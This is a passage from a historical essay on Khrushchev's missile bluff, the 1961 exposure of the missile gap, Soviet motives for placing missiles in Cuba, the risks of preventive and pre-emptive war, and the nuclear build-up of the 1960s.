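He also wanted the United States, Britain and France to leave West Berlin, which their troops had occupied since 1945 and which lay deep inside East Germany. In November 1958 he gave them six months to agree to leave. The following June he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that Western tanks sent to defend Berlin would burn and that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if war came.

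Missiles also offered the Soviet Union status that its economy could not. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sergei Khrushchev* (1996), Khrushchev's son said that Soviet output was a fifth of American output, so his father could win the country acceptance as a great power only through military strength. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* likewise describes nuclear weapons as one of the main ways the Soviet Union sought global influence.

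Khrushchev hoped to save money too. In his speech of 14 January 1960 he proposed cutting the armed forces by 1.2 million men, about a third, and said that rockets were replacing almost the whole air force. He promised that the cuts would not reduce Soviet firepower. He had told Harriman that missiles able to destroy every industrial centre in Europe and the United States would cost 30 billion roubles over five or six years, but added that he was talking about "potentialities". Boasting about such missiles cost much less than building them. But in July 1961, during a new dispute over Berlin, he suspended the troop cuts and raised military spending by about a third.

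A simple calculation suggests why the boasts failed to win Berlin. Let *p* be the chance, as Americans saw it, that the missiles existed, *q* the chance that Khrushchev would fire them if the West refused him, *L* the harm they would do, and *C* the harm of abandoning the city. Giving way would make sense only if *p* × *q* × *L* was greater than *C*. Khrushchev's boasts raised *p* but did little to raise *q*, because American bombers would have destroyed much of the Soviet Union in return. He also lowered *q* by repeatedly admitting in public that his country would suffer terribly in a nuclear war. From 1958 to 1961 most American officials believed that the missiles existed or soon would, but they still refused to abandon Berlin.

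### Why people believed him

Khrushchev's bluff rested on real successes, the R-7's flights and the satellites. He told interviewers that a sputnik was just an ICBM with instruments in place of the bomb. In November 1957, according to Time's *Shooting Match*, he challenged the Americans to a rocket contest, "just like a rifle-shooting match". He ran little risk of losing, since the Atlas had not yet had a successful flight. In the same interview he said that the first Soviet rocket had hit the bull's-eye. If he meant the R-7, this was false, since the first one had failed in May.

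The short gap between the Soviet and American missile programs also helped Khrushchev. The Soviet Union had flown an ICBM over its full range first, so a lead in deployment seemed like the natural next step. Had it been ten years behind in rocketry, Americans would have dismissed his talk of mass production.

The bluff also depended on hiding how many missiles followed the successful tests. According to the CIA's history, the Soviet Union guarded its strategic programmes more closely than anything else. Khrushchev could therefore publicise the tests without revealing that launch sites were empty. The Americans had no good way to check until satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960.

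### How it worked against him

Khrushchev wanted the Americans to feel weaker so that they would be more accommodating. They did feel weaker, but they responded by building missiles. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, notes that after Sputnik the United States sent medium-range missiles to Europe to reassure its allies, with 60 Thors going to Britain, 30 Jupiters to Italy and 15 Jupiters to Turkey. Each could hit the Soviet Union. Khrushchev's exaggerations about how many missiles he could fire had helped bring American missiles close to the Soviet border.

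Khrushchev could not easily undo the damage from his bluff. Showing that the Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs would have been the best way to slow the American missile programmes, but it would also have revealed Soviet weakness while American bombers could still reach the country. So he kept boasting while Congress funded Polaris and Minuteman.

His claims also gave the Americans more reason to find out the truth. Parkinson and Potter date serious American worry about a Soviet lead in missiles to 1957, the year of the first ICBM announcement. The Americans spent a great deal of money on the search that followed and lost a U-2 in May 1960. From April 1961 they and the British also had an informant inside Soviet military intelligence, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who told them that Khrushchev was exaggerating. By September, when the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, Khrushchev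 could no longer count on hiding how few missiles he had.

### The decision to tell him

American officials then had to decide whether to let Khrushchev know that they no longer believed in the missile gap. If he thought they still believed in it, he might press harder over Berlin, expecting them to back down. In Vienna that June, he had given Kennedy a new deadline on Berlin of the end of the year. But telling him might make him speed up his missile programme, and would show him how much the satellites could see. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, later wrote that the government judged silence to be more dangerous. It also briefed its allies, including some that it knew Soviet spies had penetrated, so that the spies would pass the same message to Moscow.

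Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave the public version on 21 October 1961 to the Business Council, a group of company heads meeting at Hot Springs, Virginia. A deputy secretary could say things that would have sounded like a threat coming from the president. But Kennedy and the State Department approved the text, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed long extracts.

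Gilpatric described American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, without saying how many missiles the Soviet Union had. He said "we have a second-strike capability which is at least as extensive" as a Soviet first strike, meaning that the American weapons left after a surprise attack would do at least as much damage as the whole undamaged Soviet force. He also told the Kremlin how he knew. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that the Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

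In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric explained that his Hot Springs speech was meant to address both the Soviet Union over access to Berlin and the anxieties of the NATO allies, whom Khrushchev had been threatening for years. In another interview, held by WGBH, he said that he and McNamara had known since February or March that the gap favoured the United States, and that the speech was the last in a series of statements meant to publicise this. Khrushchev could have read the earlier statements, but the White House had disowned McNamara's February remark, whereas it stood behind Gilpatric's speech.

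### Malinovsky and the 50-megaton bomb

Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, replied two days later at a party congress in Moscow. He said that Gilpatric had presumably spoken with Kennedy's knowledge and that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. He offered no evidence of a larger missile force, and by then Soviet leaders were talking more about the size of their bombs.

On 30 October a Soviet bomber dropped the largest bomb ever tested, with a yield of about 50 megatons, over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Its designers had planned for 100 megatons but replaced some of the uranium with lead to reduce the fallout. Physicists had been working on the bomb since the summer, and Khrushchev announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric's speech, although people sometimes describe it as the answer to that speech. The test was part of a series that the Soviet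 Union had begun on 1 September, ending a pause of almost three years.

The bomb was nearly useless as a weapon. It weighed about 27 tonnes, five times as much as the R-7's warhead, so only a slow, specially altered aircraft could carry it. Thirty-six Atlas warheads weighed the same in total and, by the cube-root rule for blast damage, could have devastated more than three times the area. The test demonstrated Soviet skill in bomb design, but it did not show that Khrushchev had more missiles.

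American officials treated it mainly as a problem of public confidence. Smith (1961) circulated a draft statement for Kennedy in *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council, November 11*. The statement blamed "irresponsible headlines" for needless alarm and insisted that the United States had not lost its military lead.

### Whether the speech calmed Berlin

Khrushchev withdrew his Berlin deadline on 17 October, in the same speech in which he announced the bomb. Gilpatric spoke later, so his speech cannot have caused this. The Berlin Wall is a better explanation. East Germany had been losing its young and educated people through West Berlin, and in August its government closed the border. Morgan cites the historian Hope Harrison, who thinks the wall was Khrushchev's compromise, a way to preserve East Germany without provoking the West. Once the wall was in place, he needed a new treaty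 much less.

The speech may have discouraged Khrushchev from setting another deadline, but it did not end the dispute. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin within a week, and in early 1962 Soviet aircraft interfered with Western flights to the city. In *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), which uses records of the Soviet leadership's meetings, Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali describe a talk that January in which he told his colleagues he wanted to keep up the pressure, comparing it to wine poured just above the rim of a glass without spilling. He evidently thought he could no longer force the issue, at least for the moment, but he had not given up.

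### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, whose revolutionary government under Fidel Castro had become a Soviet ally. Historians still disagree about how far he meant them to make up for the missile force he had claimed to have, which Gilpatric had shown did not exist.

The American lead in nuclear weapons gave Khrushchev a strong reason to try placing missiles in Cuba. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) counts 36 Soviet ICBMs against 203 American ones in October 1962, and puts the American lead in all nuclear weapons at about nine to one. According to Morgan, Khrushchev planned to send Cuba 36 medium-range missiles and 24 of a longer-range type. These would have raised the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to reach the United States from 36 to 96. The Soviet Union already had many missiles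 of these types, so he did not need to wait years for better ICBMs. A Cuban recollection published by the Cold War International History Project (2024) includes the phrase "parity in the cheapest way".

Horelick and Rush favoured this explanation in the 1960s, seeing the deployment as a quick way to repair a position that had depended on deception. Kahan and Long, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, also looked for the causes in how the two countries' strategic policies had affected each other over the previous years. None of these writers had access to the Soviet records, so they inferred Khrushchev's aims largely from his actions.

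Sergei Khrushchev rejected the explanation. He said in a Project Jukebox interview that some fifty more missiles would have made no difference against such a large American force, just as buying five lottery tickets instead of one barely improves the chance of winning. He also recalled in a National Park Service interview that when Kennedy talked of destroying the Soviet Union many times over, his father answered that destroying the United States once was enough for him.

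The lottery comparison works if the Soviet aim was to win a nuclear war, which was out of reach with or without the missiles in Cuba, but it is less persuasive if the aim was to be sure of retaliating. An American attack might have destroyed nearly all of the few dozen Soviet ICBMs, but destroying both those and the missiles in Cuba at once would have been harder. Kennedy also had to worry about how a near-doubling or tripling of the threat would look, even if his generals thought it changed little.

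#### Defending Cuba

Khrushchev himself said he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) record him defending his decisions to Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, on 30 October 1962, two days after agreeing to remove the missiles. The minutes are valuable because he was speaking in private and so soon afterwards, but he also had to persuade an ally that he had not surrendered. He had just obtained an American promise not to invade Cuba, so protecting Cuba was the one aim he could claim to have achieved.

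Kennedy disputed this account. According to a Soviet record at the National Security Archive, he told Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, that the United States had not threatened to invade in the spring or summer of 1962. That was hard for Soviet leaders to believe after the Bay of Pigs. The United States was running a secret sabotage programme, Operation Mongoose, and had rehearsed an invasion to remove a fictional dictator named Ortsac, which is Castro spelled backwards. American files released from 1989 onwards made the Soviet fear look much more reasonable than most American writers had considered it.

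In American Heritage's *The Cuban Missile Crisis as seen from the Kremlin*, Sergei Khrushchev compares Cuba to West Berlin, arguing that a great power that let such an exposed ally fall would lose the trust of its other allies. In *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996), Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov also give more weight to Nikita Khrushchev's attachment to the Cuban revolution than to the missile balance.

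Morgan makes the best case that defending Cuba was not Khrushchev's only motive. Khrushchev could have openly announced a defence treaty and sent troops with conventional weapons, and several aides and Cuban officials urged something similar. He could also have added short-range nuclear weapons, which would have threatened an invading army but not American cities. Secret missiles able to reach Washington were more likely to provoke an invasion than prevent one. Khrushchev may not have seen this, since he expected Kennedy to tolerate missiles in Cuba as the Soviet Union had tolerated the American Jupiters in Turkey. Even so, the longer-range missiles are hard to explain without the strategic balance.

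Soviet witnesses began to talk openly in the late 1980s. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, revised parts of his account within a year of publishing it because people with direct knowledge had told him more. He took Soviet concern for Cuba seriously but still gave the missile balance great weight. Fursenko and Naftali, in *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), showed how closely the decision to deploy the missiles followed Moscow's worries about losing Castro to Chinese influence. Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* treats the two aims as connected, since a more equal balance of fear would also keep Cuba safe.

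#### Berlin again

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison argued that the missile balance best explained the Soviet deployment in Cuba. The 1999 revised edition, written with Philip Zelikow, gave more weight to Berlin. With missiles in Cuba, Khrushchev could have reopened the Berlin question from a stronger position or offered to trade the missiles for Berlin. In September 1962 he told Stewart Udall, a visiting American cabinet member, that he would leave Berlin alone until after the November elections and then give Kennedy a choice between war and a treaty.

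Morgan thinks this explanation has nearly disappeared, partly because Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. But he was unlikely to raise it until the missiles were ready, and the Americans found them before then. His talk with Udall is good evidence that he hoped to use the missiles as leverage over Berlin, but weaker evidence of why he had decided four months earlier to send them.

#### The part played by the exposure

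Morgan ranks Cuban defence and the missile balance as the two main motives and doubts that either would have been enough alone. He also thinks that Gilpatric's speech, which he misdates to October 1962, deprived Khrushchev of a means of intimidating other governments. The speech did not change the balance, and Khrushchev had always known the real numbers. But he could accept a small force while the Americans overestimated it. Once they had announced that it was small, he needed real missiles to get the same effect.

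The timing suggests that the exposure alone did not lead Khrushchev to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. Weapons and Warfare traces the idea to a meeting of the Soviet Defence Council in February 1962, four months after the speech, and Morgan reports that Khrushchev's missile advisers told him it would take years to catch up. Yet on 12 April the Soviet leaders were still planning to send Cuba anti-aircraft missiles, coastal defences and 650 trainers, with no nuclear weapons. Khrushchev said he thought of sending nuclear weapons while he was in Bulgaria in May. By then he had been looking for a way to protect Castro for months, and the weakness of his ICBM force probably explains why he chose missiles that could reach the United States.

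## Whether close arrivals made war more likely in a crisis

Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because his ICBMs were few and easy to destroy. That weakness could have tempted American leaders to start a preventive war, or Soviet commanders to pre-empt in a crisis. A close arrival should make preventive war less likely but may make pre-emption in a crisis more likely.

### American talk of preventive war

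Americans talked most about preventive war in the years around the end of their atomic monopoly. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of attacking an enemy before it could bomb the United States was widespread after 1945. Leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think that they never struck first.

Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, took this talk more seriously than most of his colleagues. His 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"* showed how much American officials worried between 1949 and 1954 about the expected loss of their nuclear lead. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work links this to his wider claim that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believed.

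The government punished officials who talked publicly about starting a war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned him at once. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

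In private, officials doubted that the United States could win a war. A military committee had reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC 68 reached the same conclusion a year later. It predicted that the Soviet army would overrun most of Europe and Asia during the bombing, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

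The idea of preventive war came back after the Soviet layer-cake test of August 1953. The next month, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of an endless arms race might force the United States to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. In May 1954, a study group under the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. But that summer Eisenhower asked his senior officers what they would do with a victory that left nothing but ruin and starvation from central Germany to the Pacific. By the end of the year, official policy ruled out preventive war.

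The United States had no good moment for such a war. While it had a nuclear monopoly, it had too few bombs to be sure of winning. By the time it had more than a thousand, Soviet bombers could devastate its allies in Europe. Moral and military objections therefore both supported the decision against war, and the record does not show which would have been enough alone.

For comparison, the Soviet Union had a much longer lead over China, which tested its first fission bomb fifteen years after the Soviet Union did. China's nuclear forces were still tiny in 1969, when the two countries fought along their border. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) describes how Boris Davydov, a KGB officer in Washington, asked an American official over lunch that August what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Six days earlier,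 American intelligence agencies had written that Soviet leaders had reasons to think the best time for an attack was soon.

The Soviet Union did not attack, and Soviet officials may have spread the threat mainly to push China into negotiations. Still, Davydov was making the same argument Americans had made about the Soviet Union twenty years earlier, and the Soviet Union was far ahead of China at the time. At the later American and Soviet milestones, the lag was three years or less, so a leader who wanted a preventive war would barely have had time to build the weapons for it.

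### When it pays to strike first

Pre-emption needs a different explanation, because a government might strike first in a crisis even if it would much rather have peace. Suppose a country loses nothing if peace holds, *S* if it is struck first, and *F* if it strikes first, mainly through retaliation by whatever enemy weapons survive. If it thinks the chance of being attacked is *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *p* × *S*. Striking first brings a smaller expected loss when *F* is less than *p* × *S*, which means when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

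Let *S* be 100. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, *F* might be only 20, and the country would do better to attack once it put the chance of being attacked above 20%. If most of the enemy's weapons would survive, *F* might be 90, and the country would do better to wait unless it put that chance above 90%. During a crisis, a frightened government could easily put the chance at 25%, but it would hardly ever put it as high as 90%.

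In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling, an economist working with the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, asked whether two such governments could frighten each other into war even if both calculated rationally. Each side's fear of the other's fear might multiply a small initial risk. Suppose both governments have a threshold of 20% for striking first, and each sees a 10% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Both should wait. But each also knows that the other is worrying about the same thing. If each sees a further 15% chance that this worry will drive an otherwise peaceful opponent to attack, the total risk rises to 23.5%, and both now have a reason to strike. With a threshold of 90%, the same worries would make no difference.

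Equal numbers of weapons do not solve this problem. Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice about limiting missiles, because only missiles that survive an attack can be used to retaliate. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

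| Missiles on each side | Shots needed at each missile to leave about 100 | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 |

The two sides are equal in every row, but either side has enough missiles to disarm the other only in the first. Two countries that have just built their first few missiles may therefore be in more danger than two countries with large arsenals. Hiding missiles in submarines or protecting them in silos reduces this danger more than adding missiles does, because each enemy missile is then less likely to destroy one.

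### Wohlstetter's warning

Albert Wohlstetter, also at RAND, applied this reasoning to American forces. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence required more than owning bombs and bombers. The force had to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach the Soviet Union with enough fuel, get through Soviet air defences, and destroy targets that might have shelters. Many people by the late 1950s thought instead that two nuclear powers could not fight, and liked Oppenheimer's comparison of them to two scorpions in a bottle. The Defense Post (2024) quotes Wohlstetter's conclusion that deterrence would take "urgent and continuing US effort".

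The chances of success at each step multiply, so a low chance at any one step can leave few bombers to complete the mission. If bombers had an 80% chance at each of the five steps, about a third would complete the mission. If only 10% survived the initial attack and the other chances stayed the same, about 4% would. However, the United States had about 1,600 bombers at the end of 1957, so 4% would be about 65 bombers. A Soviet leader who expected that many to reach his cities with hydrogen bombs would still have had a strong reason not to attack.

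Wohlstetter was right that equality does not guarantee stability. But he wrote during the missile gap, and the four launchers the Soviet Union actually had in mid-1961 could not have destroyed the American bomber force. His warning applied much better to the Soviet missiles than to the American bombers, because an enemy might have destroyed nearly all of the missiles.

Soviet missiles were also slow to launch. In September 1961 Kennedy asked how long the Soviet Union needed to launch one. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him that a fuelled missile with its crew on alert could launch in 5 to 10 minutes, but a cold, unfuelled one could take up to three hours, according to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*. Even three hours was probably too low an estimate for the R-7, which took ten hours to prepare. An American Atlas could reach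 its target in half an hour.

Soviet commanders could have fuelled their R-7s at the start of a crisis, but within about a day the crews would have had to fire or drain them. The Americans might also have taken any sign of fuelling as preparation for an attack.

### The first-strike study of 1961

American officials looked at how to exploit this weakness. During the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, wrote a top-secret study of a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. He addressed it to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, on 5 September 1961.

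Kaysen (1961) began *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* with the existing war plan, SIOP-62, which he thought absurd for a war that started over Berlin. The alert force alone had almost 1,500 nuclear weapons, and the full force, with 28 hours to prepare, had about 3,400. However the war started, the plan assigned these weapons to a single list of targets that included bomber bases and cities.

| | Alert force | Full force |
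|---|---|---|
| Soviet population killed or injured | 37% | 54% |
| Soviet urban population killed or injured | 55% | 71% |
| Soviet floor space destroyed | 75% | 82% |
| Chinese population killed or injured | 10% | 16% |

Planners counted only casualties from the first 72 hours, so the true figures would have been higher. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives another estimate, of 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and more than two million Poles killed. Kaysen asked whether an attack on this scale was an appropriate next step if Soviet troops had beaten back three American divisions in Germany.

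He proposed sending bombers at low altitude from many directions, too few and too scattered for Soviet radar to recognise a raid. They would attack 88 points: 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields that bombers would use on the way to the United States, and 16 aiming points at missile sites. Many of the aircraft could hit two points, so he thought 41 bombers over their targets within fifteen minutes would be enough. He allowed for 55 to set out because some would fail on the way. He estimated Soviet deaths from the first wave at under a million, and probably not much more than half a million. The United States would hold back most of its force and tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

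Kaysen was much less sure what would happen to the United States. He wrote that anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could get through. Even a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because a handful of large bombs could wipe out New York and Chicago. So *F* might have been very low or almost as high as *S*, and nobody could find out which without starting the war.

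His numbers also show that the missile gap still distorted American thinking. He assumed that the Soviet Union had at most eight missile sites, but in one calculation of the damage it could do, he gave it 52 ICBMs. It actually had six launchers, including those at the test range. More than three-quarters of the explosive power in that calculation came from bombers, so the total would have been frightening even with the correct figure.

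Kaysen's attack would have followed an American defeat on the ground, so it would have been neither a preventive war nor strictly a pre-emptive one. General Thomas Power, who now commanded the American bombers, came closer to proposing pre-emption when he told Kennedy on 20 September that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the main Soviet nuclear targets. Burr found no sign that the president commented on this, and concludes that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons.

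Lemnitzer did not adopt Kaysen's plan for a smaller attack. In October he told Taylor that the United States could not fight a controlled war while so many of its forces were unlikely to survive an attack, because it would have to use them quickly. American weapons outnumbered Soviet ones, but their vulnerability still made it harder for Kennedy to wait.

#### An earlier briefing

In 1994, The American Prospect published notes on a briefing that Kennedy received on 20 July 1961. Colonel Howard Burris, Vice President Johnson's military aide, recorded that the presentation assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963". The magazine took this to mean that the generals were presenting an American attack, timed for when the American lead in missiles would be greatest. Allen Dulles told Kennedy that an attack a year earlier would be much less effective because it would involve fewer missiles.

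It is unclear from the notes who was to attack whom, and another passage counts against the magazine's reading. Kennedy asked whether anyone had ever assessed the damage that a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. He is unlikely to have asked this if he had just heard such an assessment. The group giving the briefing was originally set up to study what a Soviet attack would do to the United States, and Dulles may have been talking about Soviet missiles. In any case, Kennedy hated what he heard. According to Bundy, he remarked to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on the way out, "And we call ourselves the human race."

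#### The danger of a false alarm

Kaysen also described how the United States might have attacked by mistake. If Soviet actions over Berlin looked like preparations for war, Strategic Air Command would launch its alert bombers, which could fly for about six hours before they needed a final order to go on. By then, more than half of the force might be in the air. If the alarm proved false, the bombers would come home and need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again, so a recall would leave the country much weaker for most of a day.

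Kaysen feared that officials would therefore resist admitting that an alarm was false once the bombers had left. Under the simple rule, calling the bombers back would make an enemy attack more damaging, so a smaller suspicion would justify going ahead. The year before, Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* had warned of accidents and false alarms and recommended a force that could survive an attack. Commanders with such a force can wait and check whether the alarm is real.

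### Cuba as a test

The American lead was even clearer during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A later count by the defence analyst Anthony Cordesman, quoted in The American Prospect, gave the United States about 2,000 medium and heavy bombers and over 200 ICBMs, against 135 Soviet long-range bombers and a few unreliable ICBMs. If superiority makes a government confident, the American government should have been confident then.

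Kennedy does not sound confident in the meetings he secretly recorded. On the first day he asked what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him. Preble and Ruiz report that only six to eight of the missiles in Cuba were ready to fire when the American blockade began, but American officials did not know that. Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned Kennedy that the best possible air strike would destroy about 90% of the known missiles. That might have left two or three, each able to destroy a city.

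Kennedy ended the crisis partly by making a concession. His brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The administration denied for years that it had made a deal, so Americans came to believe that Khrushchev had simply given in to superior force.

Khrushchev had good reasons to give way. Castro was pressing him to be ready to start a nuclear war, but with perhaps thirty ICBM launchers, the Soviet Union could not have disarmed the United States in a first strike. Khrushchev would have suffered almost as much by striking first as by striking second, so his *F* was close to his *S*. His weak missile force made an American first strike more tempting but gave him little reason to strike first himself.

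A nuclear war could also have begun without an order from either leader. On 27 October American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. As Preble and Ruiz tell it, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire his one nuclear torpedo, but a more senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The story depends heavily on one witness, and other Soviet veterans have doubted that the captain came so close to firing. But a crew under attack and out of contact with Moscow had good reason to think it had to fire immediately or lose the chance, and the size of the American arsenal could not have reassured it.

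### Whether superiority helped

C. Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's treasury secretary, was sure that the American arsenal was "what made the Russians back off." Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, gives a reason he might be right. A government that expects to lose less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so it should hold out longer in a crisis. Kroenig compared 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents and found that the side with more weapons won more often. In his later *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

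The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann did not find that nuclear weapons make a state's threats more successful. According to CNAS (2014), they studied about 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another do something. Preble and Ruiz cite their finding that nuclear-armed states succeeded in 16% of their threats against opponents without nuclear weapons, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33% of theirs. Governments with nuclear weapons may make more ambitious demands, so these figures need not mean that the weapons reduce the chance of success, but they make it hard to believe that the weapons increase it much.

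Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help at all in making threats, while Kroenig asked whether having more of them helps against another nuclear power, so they could both be right. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also re-examined Kroenig's cases in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*. His 52 pairs came from only 20 crises, in which the superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates. His result therefore depends on how he counted the pairs and which other factors he controlled for.

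Preble and Ruiz object that, under the theory, the weaker government should never start a crisis if both sides know who has more weapons, because that decides who will back down. Khrushchev knew how weak he was and sent the missiles anyway. Kroenig could answer that Khrushchev hoped to finish installing them before the Americans noticed, and that he withdrew them once the Americans did.

Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, thought nuclear superiority had mattered little. In 1982 he, McNamara, Rusk and three other former officials wrote that American ships, aircraft and troops near Cuba had been decisive, because nuclear war would already have been a catastrophe for both countries. By then Bundy and McNamara were campaigning for arms control, but they were right about the forces in the Caribbean. Khrushchev could neither break the blockade nor defend the island without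 nuclear weapons, and that would have been true even if the two nuclear arsenals had been equal.

Preble and Ruiz agree with Bundy, relying mainly on Kennedy's words. They discount Dillon, who did not know about the Jupiter deal, but they wrongly say that Rusk did not know either, when in fact he had suggested what Robert Kennedy should tell the ambassador. A bigger weakness is that Kennedy's words are evidence only of his own views. He may have taken no comfort from American superiority while Khrushchev feared it, and Khrushchev made most of his later statements to defend his retreat.

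*Survivability, Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, emphasizes which forces could survive an attack. This explains more of what happened in 1961 and 1962 than a count of warheads does. Kaysen could plan his raid because the Soviet bombers and missiles stood in the open at a few known bases, and Kennedy held back because he could not be certain of destroying them all. A few years later, such a raid was hopeless. A government paper published by the Office of the Historian forecast that by the middle of 1969 the United States would lose some 30 million people even if it struck first with 1,950 Minuteman missiles and spent $80 billion on defences. The United States would still have had plenty of weapons, but the Soviet Union would have had too many missiles in silos and submarines for a first strike to destroy.

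### How little twenty crises can prove

All these writers are arguing over a very small number of events. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that good historians accept uncertainty and particular circumstances, which disappoints officials who want general lessons. Statistics do not solve the problem of having so few cases. If each of Kroenig's 20 crises had carried a separate 14% chance of nuclear war, all 20 would still have ended without one about one time in twenty. The odds would be about the same if each of the four main crises between 1956 and 1962 (Suez, the two over Berlin, and Cuba) had carried a 53% chance. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore compatible with anything from quite safe to extremely dangerous crises.

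The record also lacks the case that matters most for near-ties, a severe crisis between two countries with small, exposed forces of about the same size. The United States and the Soviet Union were close in ICBMs only in 1959 and 1960, when the United States had a dozen or fewer and the Soviet Union had at most four. The worst confrontation in those years came in May 1960, when Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris over the U-2 flight. Even then the Americans had well over a thousand bombers, so neither country had to decide what to do with a handful of missiles it was about to lose.

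## How much close arrivals drove the build-up of weapons

At the end of 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had sixteen ICBM launchers between them. Ten years later they had more than 2,400. The close arrivals of the 1950s may have caused this growth by making each government afraid of falling behind, or both countries might have built nearly as many launchers anyway, for their own reasons.

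Historians can use the figures to measure how many weapons each side built and how quickly, but they have to infer why.

### Warheads, megatons and money

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Total US yield (megatons) | US ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM launchers | US defence spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 2,880 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
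| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 20,491 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 15,153 | 854 | 225 | 51 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 9,695 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 82 |

The American warhead figures are official. In 1993 the government declassified the figures up to 1961, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010), and the later ones appear in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). The Soviet warhead figures are estimates by outside researchers. The launcher counts come from the early edition of Norris and Cochran's compilation, and the yields come from the 1997 edition, which took them from figures the Department of Energy released in 1994. The spending figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, come from the historical tables of the US Office of Management and Budget. Older compilations differ somewhat. Gartner's *U.S. strategic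 nuclear weapons* gives 20,434 American warheads for 1960, about a tenth more than the official count.

When the race was most intense depends on which of these measures is used. The number of American warheads grew about sixtyfold in the 1950s and peaked at 31,255 in 1967, but their combined explosive power peaked in 1960. It had risen from 73 megatons in 1953 to 17,546 in 1957 as hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile, and it nearly halved in 1961, when the Air Force was retiring some of its heaviest bombs.

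American defence spending almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1953, mainly because of the Korean War. It rose by less than a fifth between 1955 and 1965, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building their first ICBMs, and fell from over 10% to about 7% of national output. Most of the later increase paid for the war in Vietnam. The total defence budget therefore shows little sign of a missile race.

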